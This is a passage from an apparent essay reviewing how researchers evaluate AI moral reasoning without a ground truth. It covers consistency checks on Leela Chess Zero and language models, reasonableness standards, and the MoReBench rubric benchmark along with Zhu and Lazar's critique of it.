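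More generally, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark's designers have to assume there are objective moral facts in order to call an answer morally correct, and that AI researchers usually have no good grounds for this assumption. They add that even if they are wrong about the nature of ethics, a benchmark would fail because of the range of situations a system meets in the real world. They would prefer researchers to talk about values, because researchers would then have to specify which values and whose.

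The argument about moral facts seems to prove less than claimed. If designers can't justify assuming that moral facts exist, then nobody knows whether a benchmark measures ethics, but one might still do so. The proposal about values is more convincing. A test of whether a system follows a hospital's stated values can have definite answers, just as a disciplinary panel can decide whether a doctor broke a code. But the hospital's values may be bad, and so may the code.

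Snoswell and colleagues agree that moral ground truth is generally unavailable, except in extreme cases. A benchmark of such cases could catch a system that rates burning a cat as acceptable, but it couldn't rank a decent system against an ethicist because the cases are too easy.

They also object to combining many people's judgements into one answer, because the result can be inconsistent. Suppose three people agree that a doctor should keep a patient's secret if she promised to and nobody is in danger, and otherwise should not.

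| | Did she promise? | Is everyone safe? | Should she keep the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but different majorities believe that she promised, that everyone is safe and that she should tell. An AI system that agreed with the majority on all three questions would contradict itself.

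Snoswell and colleagues propose judging AI systems by whether they are reasonable, as people judge each other. A reasonable system reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard avoids choosing a single right answer, but somebody still has to decide which answers are acceptable. A vegan and a cattle farmer, for example, may disagree about whether "eating meat is fine" is an acceptable answer.

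### What inconsistency can reveal

Of these requirements, consistency is the easiest to test without an answer key. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for sets of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives only 40% for the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

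Chess has many such relations. For example, if a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, turning the board around can't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program much stronger than any human. It evaluates positions on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

| Two positions that should have the same value | Pairs tested | Values differ by over 0.25 | Values differ by over 0.5 |
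|---|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns, and the same board rotated or mirrored | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| A position, and the same position with the colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that let White force checkmate. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%. When the researchers let Leela search eight times as many positions, between a sixth and a third as many failures remained.

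The language models of 2023 were much less consistent. GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse in a later year, which can't happen. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions, adding a crime to a suspect's record sometimes made the model more willing to release the suspect.

Forecasts can also be checked against outcomes, so researchers can test whether consistent forecasters tend to be accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compares several AI forecasters on consistency and accuracy, and finds that some of the checks correlate strongly with the Brier score, a measure of accuracy. The checks with the strongest correlations include ones on conditional probabilities. For example, the chance that a central bank cuts rates and shares rise should equal the chance of a cut times the chance that shares rise if there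 is a cut.

In forecasting, consistency correlates with accuracy, so it is a useful early sign but not a guarantee. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of no rain every day is perfectly consistent but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be rainy. The correlation may also arise mostly because more capable models do better at both. Researchers could find it only because they knew the outcomes. Nobody can measure the same correlation for moral judgements, so the forecasting result doesn't show that consistent moral judges are more often right.

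### Consistency in moral judgements

The rules of chess guarantee that two mirrored positions have the same value, but there is rarely a similar guarantee for two moral cases. A system that would divert a trolley but wouldn't push a man in front of it is inconsistent only if the two cases are morally alike, which philosophers dispute. A test of consistency is fairer when only the wording of a case changes. ChatGPT argued both for and against the same sacrifice, so at least one of its answers was wrong if the question has a right answer.

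Even then, the inconsistency doesn't show which answer to give up, so a system can become consistent by changing the better one. Bad moral views can also be consistent. A system that judges every act by whether it makes its owner richer could give the same answer however anyone phrased the question, and so pass every check of this kind.

Hubbard and colleagues looked for a different mismatch between how hard a system rates a choice and how firmly it chooses. They gave four language models choices such as whether a company should spend a limited budget on worker safety or on reducing pollution. Like people, the models rated this kind of choice as much harder than one between safety and profit, but they were more certain than people about what to choose. Hubbard and colleagues think this makes the models less trustworthy. That is debatable, since a person can find a decision very hard and still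 be sure about it once she has made it.

### Criteria written by philosophers

Another approach is to score the reasoning and allow for several acceptable conclusions. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, is the largest attempt so far. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as deciding whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to 3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the criteria for each scenario.

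A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0. Suppose a scenario had only four criteria, with weights of 3, 2, 1 and −3. A response that meets the first and third, misses the second and avoids the fourth gets 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 of the 9 available points, for a score of 78.

Chiu and colleagues checked whether the criteria favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for an assigned conclusion and another group argued for the opposite. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly, which is good evidence that the criteria don't simply reward a particular verdict.

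But even the best available AI systems missed many of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this is mostly because the comparison was unfair. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer should consider, while the systems had to write an answer. So Zhu and Lazar asked the systems to list criteria too, for 100 of the scenarios, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the systems' lists covered.

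| System | Score for an ordinary answer | Share of the philosophers' criteria covered by its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The last two are small models, yet one of them covered more of the criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge. But a list of general points, such as considering everyone affected, could also match many of the criteria for almost any dilemma. Scoring each list against the criteria for a different scenario would help show how much of the coverage comes from such general points.

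Zhu and Lazar also counted points that appeared on only one side's list. Across 11 systems and 100 scenarios, 5,748 points appeared only on the system's list and 2,542 only on the philosophers'. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, helped decide which points counted, and GPT-5.4's own lists had the highest ratio of system-only to philosopher-only points, 4.4 to 1. Its lists may have been better or longer, but the result would have been more convincing if the judge hadn't also been one of the systems being tested. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that good moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible.

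### Whose judgement the criteria carry

Zhu and Lazar report that 44% of the human rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s own rule that criteria should be general enough. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the systems' scores for the same answers by an average of 18.4 points. Scores that depend this much on wording can't show how a system compares with ethicists in general. As with expert labels, a system also gets no credit for an important point that the philosophers missed.

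About 83% of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, Britain and Canada, and 74% were men. A more varied group might have chosen other criteria or weights. Two experts worked on each list, which is still an improvement on some earlier systems. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's answers and couldn't learn from two who disagreed. In *MoReBench* the second expert can change the list, but the final score doesn't show where the two disagreed.

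The scoring also depends on an AI model, GPT-oss-120b, which judges whether each response meets each criterion. When Chiu and colleagues compared it with human experts, it scored about 76 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The experts agreed well with each other, but not perfectly.

Researchers don't always agree on what counts as good reasoning. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) count decisiveness as one of the five qualities they assess in a system's ethical reasoning, whereas Hubbard and colleagues see too much certainty about a tragic choice as a warning sign. Both views are defensible, but a system that hesitates would do better under the second.

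*MoReBench* avoids this problem in 150 further examples by asking the system to reason according to one of five moral theories, such as Kant's or Bentham's. An expert on Kant can say whether an argument is Kantian without deciding whether Kant was right, so the criteria for these examples are less open to dispute, though they cover a narrower question.

A well-argued answer may also give reasons that played no part in producing the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper among the 69 they examined that tested whether a model's stated reasons were the ones behind its judgement. Researchers could begin to test this without moral ground truth. If a system says a doctor should keep a secret because she promised to, researchers can remove the promise from the story and see whether the verdict changes.
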